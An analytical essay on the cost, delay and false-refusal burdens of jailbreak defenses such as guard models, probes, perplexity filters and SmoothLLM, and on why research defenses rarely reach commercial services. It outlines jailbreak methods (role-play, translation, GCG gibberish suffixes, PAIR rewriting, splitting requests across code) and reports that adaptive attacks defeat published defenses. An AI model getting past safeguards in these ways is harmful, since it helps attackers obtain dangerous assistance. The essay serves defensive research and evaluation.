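# Why research defenses against jailbreaks rarely ship: computing cost, delay and false refusals

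## What a defense adds to a request

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Companies sell access to these models through chat applications and programming interfaces, and they train the models to refuse certain requests, such as one for working malware. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes attackers who write elaborate role-play prompts, translate a request into a language with little safety training behind it, append strings of gibberish found by a search program, or steer a harmless conversation toward the forbidden subject over many turns. A jailbreak defense is any method, inside or around a model, meant to stop jailbreaks.

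Researchers have published many such defenses since 2023, yet outsiders know of only a few that run in commercial services. An obvious possible reason is the extra computation they require. Judging this requires some knowledge of how a service handles a request, because the same defense can add very little computation at one stage and a prohibitive amount at another.

### How a service answers

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the network's computation over its input. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) divides the work on a request into two phases. In the reading phase, called prefill, the server runs one forward pass over all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for later passes to reuse. In the writing phase, called decode,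 each forward pass produces one new token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 passes, one after another.

Reading a prompt keeps the processor's arithmetic units busy because hundreds or thousands of tokens are processed together. Writing the answer leaves them mostly idle, because for each new token the processor has to fetch the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set in training) from memory, and the arithmetic on one token is small by comparison. To use the hardware better, services batch requests, so that a single pass can load the parameters once and add one token to each of many users' answers. With continuous batching, the usual arrangement, requests join and leave the batch between passes, so none has to wait for another's long answer to finish. Ramani and Tantawi approximate the duration of a pass as a fixed time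 plus a small amount for each active request.

*VPP* (2026), a paper on serving long prompts, notes that one user's long prompt can occupy the shared processors for some time and slow down everyone else's answers. A defense that lengthens prompts or multiplies requests has the same effect, even on users who sent nothing suspicious.

Most chat services stream the answer, showing it piece by piece while the model is still writing. OpenAI's developer documentation describes the response as arriving in chunks. The user first waits for the first piece to appear. This wait, called the time to first token, includes any time in the queue, the reading of the prompt and the first writing step. After that, what matters is whether the text arrives faster than the user reads. *Towards Resource-Efficient Serverless LLM Inference with SLINFER* (2025) puts reading speed at around 250 tokens a minute, or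 about four a second, while Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, put it at six a second. A service that writes faster than this can slow down somewhat once the text has started without making the user wait, but any delay before the first token adds to the wait. Agrawal and colleagues note that code completion is different because half a completion is of little use, so the programmer waits for the last token.

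### Where a defense can act

A defense can act on the prompt before the model reads it. A simple example is a perplexity filter, which blocks prompts that score above a set value for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. The gibberish that some automated attacks append to a request scores very high. A guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, can also catch attacks in fluent prose because it classifies by meaning. The operator can also add instructions without changing the user's words. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, put short instructions ahead of the user's prompt, one of which told the model not to go along with requests to role-play as an unsafe system.

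A check on the prompt can block the main model until it finishes, or run in parallel with it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, recommends blocking when starting the main model is too costly or risky, and running in parallel when low delay matters more than avoiding wasted work. Parallel checks are the default in at least one of OpenAI's software kits, whose documentation warns that the model may already have consumed tokens, or even used tools, by the time the check flags the prompt.

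A defense can also run the model several times, or run it on an altered prompt. SmoothLLM, a defense from 2023, makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes characters in each, runs the model on every copy and goes by the majority outcome. Changing a few characters is meant to break a brittle attack string but leave an ordinary question understandable. The extra computation is done by the served model itself, usually the most expensive component in the system.

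A defense can also check the model's answer. Abdulkadir's system passes each finished exchange to a small classifier and replaces the answer with a standard refusal if the estimated probability of harm is too high. This is straightforward if the user hasn't seen the answer yet. With streaming, the operator must either hold the text back until the check is done, which defeats the purpose of streaming, or judge an unfinished text. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns developers that partial answers may be harder to evaluate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers developed at Anthropic that judge the text while it is unfinished. They score the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, taking the prompt into account, and a flag blocks the rest of the answer but doesn't remove what is already on the screen.

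The last place to add a defense is inside the model. A developer can train it further on jailbreak attempts paired with refusals, which changes the parameters but not the serving process. Or the developer can attach an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads internal signals the model already computes. Wang and colleagues exclude retraining from their survey because they reserve the word "guardrail" for defenses that leave the parameters unchanged, but any comparison of defenses' drawbacks should include it. Retraining adds computation only at training time, but the changed parameters affect the answer to every request, including harmless ones.

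### Four costs that move separately

A defense can require more computation, delay responses, cause false refusals and make answers worse. The operator pays for the computation. The other three effects fall on users, although the operator also loses business if users leave because of them.

Computation and waiting time come apart because of the shared batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model on one processor with short prompts:

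time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, and b the number of requests in the batch. B is the number of bytes the processor can fetch from memory per second, and C is the number of arithmetic operations it can perform per second. The left-hand term is the time to fetch the parameters, which is the same for any b, while the right-hand term is the time for arithmetic, which grows with b. The two are equal when b = p × C ÷ (2 × B). With two bytes per parameter and a processor that performs a thousand trillion operations and fetches 3.3 trillion bytes per second, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100, b is about 300. Up to that batch size, adding a request does not lengthen the pass.

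If a defense runs ten altered copies of a prompt side by side, the user waits about as long as for one copy, but the operator gives up ten places in the batch, nine of which could have gone to other customers. Ten copies of a long prompt do take longer to read than one, because reading is limited by arithmetic, unless the operator spreads them over several machines. By contrast, a blocking guard model may need only a few percent of the main model's computation, but its whole running time is added to the user's wait for the first token.

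Average response times can hide a long wait for the first token. Wang and colleagues define extra delay as the mean response time with the guardrail minus the mean response time without it. A hypothetical service might show its first token after 0.5 seconds and complete the answer after 10. By that definition, a 0.3-second check on the finished answer adds 0.3 seconds of delay. But if the service withholds the text until the check ends, the first token appears after 10.3 seconds instead of 0.5.

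False refusals, also called over-refusals, are refusals of harmless requests. Faster hardware doesn't reduce them, because they depend on how well a detector separates harmful requests from harmless ones and on the threshold at which the operator lets it act. Lowering that threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. A defense can also make answers worse, which is harder to notice because a count of refusals doesn't include these cases. The user gets a reply, but it is vaguer because training has made the model cautious, or it misses the question because the defense scrambled the characters in a line of code.

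### Estimating the computation

A model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the factor of two comes from each parameter taking part in one multiplication and one addition. The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which also includes a term for relating each token to the ones before it. This term grows with the length of the text. In a standard model whose internal signals are 8,192 numbers wide, it is around one percent of 2N at 1,000 tokens and equals 2N only at about 98,000 tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, N is the number of parameters that the token passes through.

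For a served model with 70 billion parameters, the estimate gives 140 billion operations per token, so a request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer takes 182 trillion. A guard model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion operations per token, so reading both prompt and answer adds 10.4 trillion, or 5.7 percent. If the served model has only 8 billion parameters, the same guard adds 50 percent. A percentage for compute overhead, the extra computation that a defense needs, therefore means little without knowing how much computation the served model uses. Operation counts also understate the processor time of models that write at length, such as a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They count a written token the same as a read one, although writing ties up the processor for longer.

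Many checks see only part of the traffic. The general formula allows for this:

defended cost = base cost + (share of traffic checked × cost of the check), added up over all checks

The formula covers every method described above. Running the model ten times instead of once adds nine runs, each at the full base cost and on all traffic, for an overhead of 900 percent. Retraining adds nothing per request. The formula leaves out one small saving, the work the main model avoids when a blocking check rejects a request.

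The share matters most in a cascade, where a detector that needs little compute examines everything and passes only the suspicious cases to one that needs more. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) treats that share as a budget the operator can fix in advance. If the 4-billion-parameter guard from the example reads everything and sends 5 percent of exchanges to a second guard as large as the served model, the second stage adds an average of 0.05 × 182, or 9.1 trillion operations. Together the two stages add 10.7 percent to the base compute, whereas running the large guard alone on all traffic would double it. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), which is about saving money in general rather than safety, does the same calculation for three stages that cost 1, 2 and 100 units. If 90 percent of requests go on to the second stage and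 10 percent to the third, the average is 1 + 1.8 + 10 = 12.8. It also warns that the shares can shift after launch until a cascade no longer saves anything. In the guard example, if the share of suspicious cases rose from 5 to 20 percent, the overhead would rise from 10.7 to about 26 percent.

### Counting errors

Three rates describe how well a defense distinguishes attacks from ordinary requests, and they have different denominators. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts and 99,900 are harmless. A detector flags 80 of the attempts and 200 of the harmless requests, and the service refuses all 280. The model itself refuses 15 of the 20 attempts the detector misses, and the other 5 obtain the harmful answer.

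| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | attempts that obtain the harmful answer, by all attempts | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% |
| False positive rate | harmless requests flagged, by all harmless requests | 200 ÷ 99,900 = 0.2% |
| Flag rate | all requests flagged, by all requests | 280 ÷ 100,000 = 0.28% |

The detector missed 20 percent of the attempts, but the attack success rate is 5 percent because an attacker also has to get past the model's own training. Wang and colleagues report the share that gets past the detector separately, as the pass guardrail rate. The detector's error rate also differs from the whole system's on harmless requests. If the model itself refuses another 300 of them, users get 500 false refusals, or 0.5 percent, while the detector's false positive rate is still 0.2 percent.

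Because attacks are rare, even with a false positive rate of 0.2 percent, 200 of the 280 flagged requests, or 71 percent, came from people who had done nothing wrong. In a cascade, a flag from the first detector leads only to a second check, so each stage has its own flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues use "flag rate" to mean the proportion of queries that the complete system refuses.

Researchers can compute a false positive rate because they know which of their test prompts are harmless. An operator has no such labels for live traffic and can directly observe only the flag rate, the share of all requests that the defense flags. If nearly all requests are harmless, the false positive rate cannot be much higher than the flag rate, even if every flag is a mistake.

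## Four explanations of why defenses stay in papers

The argument that computing cost, delay and false refusals keep developers from using research defenses assumes that developers don't use them. There is little public evidence on this, and it partly contradicts that assumption. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe running defenses that draw on published research.

### What developers say they run

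The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had two guard models, one for prompts and one for answers. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent with several layers of defense in July 2025.

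OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes some of those layers. Small, fast classifiers pick out content about biology or self-harm, and a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then checks it against a written policy. OpenAI also trains its main reasoning models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the safety policies themselves and has it reason about them before answering. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes activation probes for detecting cyberattack requests in prompts. The findings informed probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

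The status of Anthropic's newer system, the cascade of a probe and a classifier, is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues write that it guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the month of traffic they report, December 2025, came from a shadow deployment. In a shadow deployment, a detector runs on real requests and the operator records its verdicts without acting on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the same month simply "deployment". The published results therefore don't show that the new system has refused any customer's request.

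None of these accounts mentions SmoothLLM or any other defense that runs several altered copies of a prompt. Timm and colleagues recommend defenses to developers, drawing partly on what companies have already documented and deployed. They list monitors for the model's reasoning and internal signals, filters on prompts and answers, and training the model to put a developer's instructions ahead of a user's. None of these methods requires running the main model several times for each prompt.

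Companies may run defenses they haven't described. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reviews what four companies disclosed about their strongest models of mid-2025, all of which the companies said might help extremists make biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI had published a reasonable outline of their safeguards. Google DeepMind did not specify in its report whether classifiers blocked harmful answers, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining them. DeepMind then published a detailed paper on probes in January 2026, so a company's silence at one date is poor evidence about what it runs or is building.

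Disclosure overall seems to be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of AI developers' openness, reports an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. But the index covers far more than safeguards, and the 2025 edition added indicators and companies, which may explain part of the drop.

### What counts as adoption

| Developer | Defense | Evidence of use | Origin |
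|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Constitutional Classifiers, first version | Deployed with Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's own published research |
| Anthropic | Cascade of probe and classifier | Shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, December 2025 | Anthropic's redesign, using a published type of probe |
| OpenAI | Small classifiers, then Safety Reasoner | Part of the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | Developed in-house |
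| OpenAI | Deliberative alignment | Training of its main reasoning models | OpenAI's own published research |
| Google | Probes for cyberattack requests | Running in user-facing Gemini | Published probe designs, modified |
| xAI | "Filters" for biological and chemical weapons | Company statement only | Not disclosed |

The table contains no confirmed case of a company running an outside group's published defense unchanged. If a developer's use of its own published research counts as adoption, there are at least two cases, the first Constitutional Classifiers and deliberative alignment. The number is higher still if rebuilding a published idea in-house also counts.

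Google had to modify published probe designs before using them in Gemini, though an academic would still recognize the method. Kramár and colleagues credit the linear probe to Alain and Bengio in 2016, and several later refinements to other researchers. But probes trained on short prompts performed badly on long ones, which are common in a commercial service, so Kramár's team changed how the probe combines its scores across a prompt.

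Some research ideas do reach commercial services, mostly through developers' own research teams. The question is why published methods seldom arrive in the form that was tested, and why there is no public record of whole families of them being used.

### Price

The most direct evidence that heavy computation and false refusals keep defenses out of services comes from the defenses' developers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of the first version, reports that an early prototype refused too many harmless requests and used so much computation that it might not be practical to deploy. Anthropic then reduced both problems, but Cunningham and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the improved version's 23 percent compute overhead and 0.38 percent refusal rate had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

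Other developers make similar statements. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every conversation with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. OpenAI says that its reasoning-based checks can take too much time and computation to scale easily to all content on a platform. Both checks use only one additional model. Operators unwilling to double their computation are very unlikely to consider a defense that multiplies it by ten.

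False refusals also help explain why defenses stay in papers. Kramár and colleagues point out that requests for help with a cyberattack look much like requests for help defending against one, and somewhat like ordinary programming questions. When they chose the thresholds for their probes, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic more weight than any other kind of error, including missed attacks. Academic authors often don't measure false refusals. Wang and colleagues, who have no commercial service to defend, complain that evaluations of guardrails frequently overlook both false refusals and computation. A method can therefore look excellent in a paper but refuse too many ordinary requests, or need too much computation, to be usable.

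The developers' statements call for some caution. Cunningham and colleagues were presenting a successor that used less compute, which gave them a reason to stress the old system's drawbacks. A year earlier, Anthropic had described the same overhead as moderate and said the system added "only minimal additional cost". It later deployed Constitutional Classifiers with Opus 4, though perhaps in a version that used less compute than the one it had measured.

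OpenAI's spending also suggests that developers will tolerate a substantial overhead. It reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16 percent of total compute in some recent launches. This adds up to 19 percent to the compute used for everything else (16 ÷ 84), not far below the figure that Cunningham and colleagues call limiting. OpenAI describes this as heavy use at launch, when its policies are strictest, and adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. An overhead of about a fifth may be acceptable for some products and periods but too high to apply to every model and subject. The cost explanation holds without this qualification for defenses that multiply runs of the main model.

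### Engineering

According to the engineering explanation, early defenses were expensive to run because they were wastefully designed. The first Constitutional Classifiers ran on all traffic, nearly all of it harmless. Anthropic later rebuilt the system as a cascade with a probe as its first stage, and puts the added computation at roughly 1 percent, with fewer refusals than before.

The same basic design appears at all three companies. At Google, Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which a probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones. OpenAI's small classifiers also run before a check that uses more compute, although they sort requests by topic rather than looking specifically for jailbreaks. This shared design is better evidence than any one company's figures, but the companies didn't arrive at it fully independently, because Google's team built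 on earlier probe work by Cunningham and others.

Strong defenses should be common by now if running costs were the only obstacle and engineers had removed it. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested the flagship models of four developers for universal jailbreaks, meaning single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a field. They found many in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, and none in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Gemini result shows that a company can have an inexpensive method in production and still leave large gaps. It does not show that Google's probes fail, because the probes Kramár and colleagues describe look for cyberattacks in prompts, while the tests also covered chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

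Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defenses. That suggests a version of the engineering explanation in which the obstacle is now building a defense rather than running it. A detector that adds 1 percent to each request can still take a skilled team many months to train, test and repair, and a developer pays for that work before serving any requests. Probes also require access to the model's internal signals. A company that rents a model through a programming interface usually has no such access, so it can't get the savings unless the model's developer provides them.

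### Weak protection

Some researchers doubt that cost matters much, because they doubt that the defenses work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that strong adaptive attacks, meaning ones designed with knowledge of the defense, bypass published defenses against jailbreaks. A paper that tests its defense only on older, fixed attacks can therefore report excellent protection that disappears once someone designs an attack against that defense. Such a defense would not be worth shipping even if it required no extra computation, because ordinary users would get false refusals while the most capable attackers got through.

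Developers and government testers concede much of this. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite *The Attacker Moves Second* for the view that doing so is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which works with developers to test their safeguards, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

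Yet in two cases developers responded to a weakness by adding another layer or redesigning the defense. Kramár and colleagues judge refusal training too weak on its own, so they add a monitor. Cunningham and colleagues redesigned Constitutional Classifiers partly because attackers had learned to split a harmful request across pieces of computer code, or to have the model answer in coded language that a check on the answer alone would miss.

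This makes it hard to know how often weakness has caused a developer to reject a published method. In these accounts, developers explaining why a defense was hard to deploy mention computation, time and refusals. They discuss vulnerability to attack mainly as a problem that remains in systems they run anyway. The failures are well documented, but we can only infer that they led developers to reject the methods. That inference is most plausible for methods whose only claimed benefit was a low attack success rate in a paper.

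### Stakes

A developer may accept a defense that has serious drawbacks or protects imperfectly if the harm is grave enough. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) reports that his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for requests about biological misuse, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. He attributes the difference to companies' targeted investment in a narrow set of subjects. AISI reaches the same conclusion and finds little relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. The two accounts come from the same institute and share data, so they count as one body of evidence. Davies also admits that hours of expert effort are a rough measure.

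The timing of deployments also suggests that price alone does not govern these decisions, since the supposed danger of a model matters too. Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers in the hope of safely releasing models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI Lab Watch notes that the four companies announced safeguards for models they thought might have dangerous biological capabilities. They said that other models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lacked these capabilities and so did not need robust safeguards.

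Biology is an imperfect test case, however, because it may also be easier to defend. AISI observes that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to guard without obstructing ordinary users. Few customers have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a strict detector refuses few legitimate requests. Better protection for biology could therefore reflect either the greater harm or fewer false refusals.

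Cyberattacks are a useful test of the two explanations because they can do great harm, but a lot of legitimate work resembles them. Google runs probes for cyberattacks even though false alarms are hard to avoid, and Timm and colleagues name cyberattacks and biological weapons as the areas where developers have made the most effort. Both facts favor the stakes explanation. That explanation is too narrow if it covers only catastrophes, since OpenAI also uses Safety Reasoner for self-harm.

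### How the explanations combine

A simplified account of the developer's decision shows how the explanations are related. Adding a defense is worthwhile if

attempts × fall in attack success rate × harm per success > computation + delay + false refusals + worse answers + development

with both sides in the same unit, such as money. The price explanation is a claim that the right-hand side is too large, and the engineering explanation that better design has made most of it small. On the weak-protection explanation the fall in attack success is close to zero. The stakes explanation concerns the harm per success, which varies enormously from subject to subject.

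All four explanations can be true at once. Running ten copies of every prompt may take too much computation for any purpose, while a probe adds almost none. A skilled team may defeat the probe in a few days, but the developer may still use it to block requests about biological weapons, because it stops less skilled attackers and slows the others down. The developer may decide that the probe isn't worth using against requests for insults or pirated software.

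Some of these explanations conflict. If a defense had no effect on attackers, it would have no benefit however terrible the harm, and guarding biology would be pointless. Anyone who holds the strongest form of the weak-protection view therefore has to explain the existing deployments in some other way, for example as attempts to satisfy a company's own safety policy. The price and engineering explanations also conflict when they concern the same defense at the same date, although a defense that was too expensive in early 2025 may have become affordable a year later.

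Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Added computation is the easiest to check, and a defense that adds 1 percent needs a different explanation from one that adds 900 percent. Delay depends on whether the service must hold back text while a check runs. If it doesn't, the defense's practical drawbacks explain much less of why it hasn't shipped. How many harmless requests a defense refuses is harder to establish, because it depends on whose requests the researchers test.

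If academic researchers mainly report attack success while operators watch refusals and running costs, both can be right about a method and still disagree about whether it is ready to use. The engineering explanation depends on whether the cheap defenses still stop jailbreaks. If developers made them cheap by letting more attacks through, the problem of stopping jailbreaks at an acceptable cost would remain unsolved.

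## How much computation published defenses add

Anyone who knows how a defense works can estimate its added computation fairly easily by counting the extra tokens it makes a model read or write. Suppose a service charges $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million tokens written. A request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer then costs $0.004 for reading and $0.006 for writing, or $0.01 in all.

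The table applies these prices to the main families of published defenses, assuming that a small model costs one twentieth as much per token as the served model. It leaves out the few tokens of a yes-or-no verdict.

| Defense | Extra work on each request | Added cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | A tiny model reads the prompt | under $0.00001 | under 0.1% |
| Guard model | A small model reads prompt and answer | $0.00026 | 2.6% |
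| Safety instruction | The served model reads 100 more tokens | $0.0004 | 4% |
| Paraphrase, small model | A small model reads and rewrites the prompt | $0.0012 | 12% |
| Self-examination | The served model rereads prompt and answer | $0.0052 | 52% |
| Paraphrase, served model | The served model reads and rewrites the prompt | $0.024 | 240% |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies | The served model does nine more full runs | $0.09 | 900% |

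List prices differ from a provider's own costs because they also have to cover research, idle hardware and profit, and because a provider may set them low to win customers. But a company that rents its model through an API pays list prices. At a million requests a day, SmoothLLM would raise that company's daily bill from $10,000 to $100,000, while a guard model would add $260.

### Answering several copies of the prompt

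Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) designed *SmoothLLM* to defend against GCG, a search program that appends gibberish to a harmful request and keeps adjusting it until the model complies. Changing a few characters in the final gibberish usually stops it from working.

One altered copy of the prompt isn't a reliable defense, because the random changes may miss the part of the string that matters. SmoothLLM therefore answers N copies, judges each answer harmful or harmless, and returns one of the answers that agree with the majority. If α is the probability that a single altered copy gets a harmless answer, the defense succeeds with probability

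P = sum, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N, of C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t)

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α at 0.8, one copy stops the attack 80 percent of the time, two copies 96 percent, and ten copies 99.4 percent. The second copy helps so much because a tie counts as harmless. The next eight copies cost eight times as much as the second one and close a gap of less than four percentage points.

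In experiments, using two copies of the prompt with a tenth of the characters swapped cut GCG's attack success rate from 98 to 13.9 percent on Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and from 52 to 3.1 percent on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Bringing both rates below 1 percent took more than six copies. For an operator who finds two copies sufficient, the defense adds 100 percent to the computation, compared with 900 percent for ten copies.

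Judging the answers can take almost no computation. Against the GCG attack, Robey and colleagues searched each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Against a different attack, they used a guard model as the judge, which adds ten readings per request.

Scrambled characters also make ordinary answers worse, so Robey and colleagues tried a variant that uses the altered copies only for the vote. If the request passes the vote as harmless, the model answers the original prompt, and this eleventh run brings the total to $0.11. An operator could save money by stopping each copy's response after 20 tokens, since refusals usually come at the start. Reading the ten altered prompts would still cost $0.04, and the whole request would cost about $0.054, more than five times the undefended price.

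Independent testers also found that SmoothLLM adds a lot of computation. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, benchmarked 15 defenses at IBM Research and named computation as SmoothLLM's main drawback. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, found that SmoothLLM increased latency and energy use by over 400 percent on one 8-billion-parameter model. Running SmoothLLM on only the most suspicious 5 percent of requests would cut its average overhead from 900 to 45 percent, which is still far more than a guard model adds by checking every request.

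### The attacker's costs and the operator's

Robey and colleagues acknowledge that SmoothLLM needs N times as many queries as an undefended model, but they point out that similar defenses for other kinds of machine learning had needed hundreds or thousands of queries per input. They also compare the number of queries the defense needs with the number the attack needs, a comparison they call "nonstandard, yet informative".

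GCG uses about 256,000 queries to produce one attack string, and SmoothLLM typically uses at most 20 to defend against it. Robey and colleagues describe the difference as five to six orders of magnitude, but it is four to five by their figures. The attack uses 12,800 times as many queries as the defense does with 20, and 128,000 times as many as it does with 2. They conclude that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker.

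Comparing a defense's computation with the attack's is reasonable for a researcher asking whether defenders can keep up with attackers, but it is the wrong baseline for an operator deciding what to run. An attacker can compute a string once and reuse it, sometimes on other companies' models. In Robey's tests, strings computed on Vicuna also worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 28.7 percent of cases. The operator has to run the defense on every request, whether or not anyone is attacking.

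In the earlier example of a service that receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them jailbreak attempts, running ten copies of each request instead of one adds 900,000 runs of the model, and 99.9 percent of those runs go to harmless requests. The attackers need 256,000 queries if they all share one string, or 25.6 million if each computes a new one. Neither figure changes the operator's bill, unless needing so many queries discourages people from attacking at all.

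The comparison also depends on choosing an attack that takes a lot of computation. PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, needs about twenty queries, according to the title of its paper. SmoothLLM uses roughly as many to defend against a single request. It is also weaker against PAIR than against attacks that use gibberish, because changing a few characters disrupts fluent prose less. With ten copies of each request, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate from 82 to 47 percent on Vicuna and from 50 to 25 percent on GPT-4.

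### Scoring or rewriting the prompt

The perplexity filter, another defense from 2023, adds almost no computation because a very small model can score the prompt. Zizzo and colleagues used GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters. GPT-2 needs about 0.25 trillion operations to read a 1,000-token prompt, or 0.14 percent of the 182 trillion that a 70-billion-parameter model needs for the whole request. On an Nvidia V100, an older processor, the filter took 0.08 seconds per prompt, while Vicuna took 5.6 seconds to write an answer.

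Robey and colleagues compared this filter with SmoothLLM on four models. Against GCG, the average attack success rate was 0.5 percent with the filter and 0.75 percent with SmoothLLM, so SmoothLLM's nine extra runs gave no advantage. Against PAIR, the average was about 36 percent with the filter, 21 percent with SmoothLLM and 53 percent with no defense. The reason to spend the extra computation on SmoothLLM is therefore its greater protection against fluent attacks such as PAIR, though some still succeed.

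A paraphrasing defense has a model restate the prompt in other words and then answers the restatement. This is meant to preserve the request while removing the attack string. It is expensive for long prompts because the model has to write out as many tokens as the user sent. If the served model does the rewriting, a 1,000-token prompt costs $0.004 to read and $0.02 to write out again, more than twice the price of the original request. For a 50-token question, the same step costs only $0.0012. Tests on short questions can therefore make paraphrasing look much cheaper than it would be for someone who pastes in a contract or a file of code.

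*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces the random character changes with paraphrases. With ten copies, each rewritten in full by the served model, the example request would cost $0.34. A small model could do the rewriting for $0.012, but the served model would still have to answer all ten versions.

### Checking with the same model or a smaller one

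In self-examination, a model judges whether its own answer is harmful. It rereads the prompt and answer, 1,300 tokens in total, and writes a short verdict. This costs about $0.005, half the price of the original request.

The size of this overhead depends on the unit. Self-examination adds 100 percent to the number of arithmetic operations, since the same model processes the same number of tokens again. It adds 52 percent to the list price, because tokens read are cheaper than tokens written. It can add much less to the running time. Zizzo and colleagues had Vicuna judge whether a prompt complied with a written policy, which took 0.49 seconds, or 9 percent of the time it needed for a full answer. The check was faster partly because it covered only the prompt, but mainly because reading is much faster than writing. The tests also handled one request at a time, which makes writing look especially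 slow compared with reading.

A guard model such as Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, saves money mostly because it can be much smaller than the model it protects. If its input price is one twentieth of the larger model's, reading 1,300 tokens costs $0.00026.

The guard also has to read instructions describing the kinds of content it should flag. If these take up 700 tokens, the guard reads 2,000 tokens in total and the cost rises to $0.0004. Zhang, Chen and colleagues rank Llama Guard among the most expensive defenses in their comparison, partly because of these long instructions. However, their cost tests used served models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about the size of the guard, so it is fair to treat both models' tokens as costing the same. Doing so when the served model is much larger overstates the guard's relative cost.

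Size doesn't fully determine running time either. Zizzo and colleagues tested Llama Guard 2 and IBM's Granite Guardian, which each have about 8 billion parameters and occupy about 16 gigabytes of memory. Llama Guard 2 took 0.14 seconds per prompt and Granite Guardian 0.95 seconds, nearly seven times as long. Longer instructions or less optimized software could explain the gap. An operator choosing between guards has to time them on its own hardware.

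### What changes the figures

A server can cache the intermediate results from reading a text and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. The reuse ends at the first token that differs, because each token's results depend on all the tokens before it.

Caching makes self-examination much cheaper if the question about harm comes at the end of the same conversation. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, rereading the 1,300 tokens costs $0.0005, and a 50-token question with a five-token verdict adds $0.0003. The overhead then falls from 52 percent to about 8 percent. A guard model can also cache its instructions, which are the same for every request.

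SmoothLLM gains little from caching. If it changes a tenth of the characters at random, the first change comes after about ten characters on average, and the server has to process the rest of each copy from scratch. The copies can share only text that the defense doesn't change, such as an operator's fixed instructions at the start.

Running copies side by side in a batch adds much less time than computation, so measuring only time understates how much computation a defense uses. In one set of Robey's tests with Vicuna, two copies took 3.5 seconds and ten copies took 4.2, an increase of 18 percent for five times as many runs. With Llama 2 on a different processor, the increase was 33 percent. These tests ran on research hardware, where the extra copies didn't displace paying customers' requests.

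Robey and colleagues give no time for the undefended model in that comparison, so their figures show how much time further copies add but not the total slowdown. Zizzo and colleagues measured 18 seconds per prompt for SmoothLLM and 5.6 for Vicuna alone. The ratio of those times is not a reliable measure of the slowdown, because SmoothLLM used about 13 gigabytes of memory and Vicuna used 26, which suggests that the two tests used different models.

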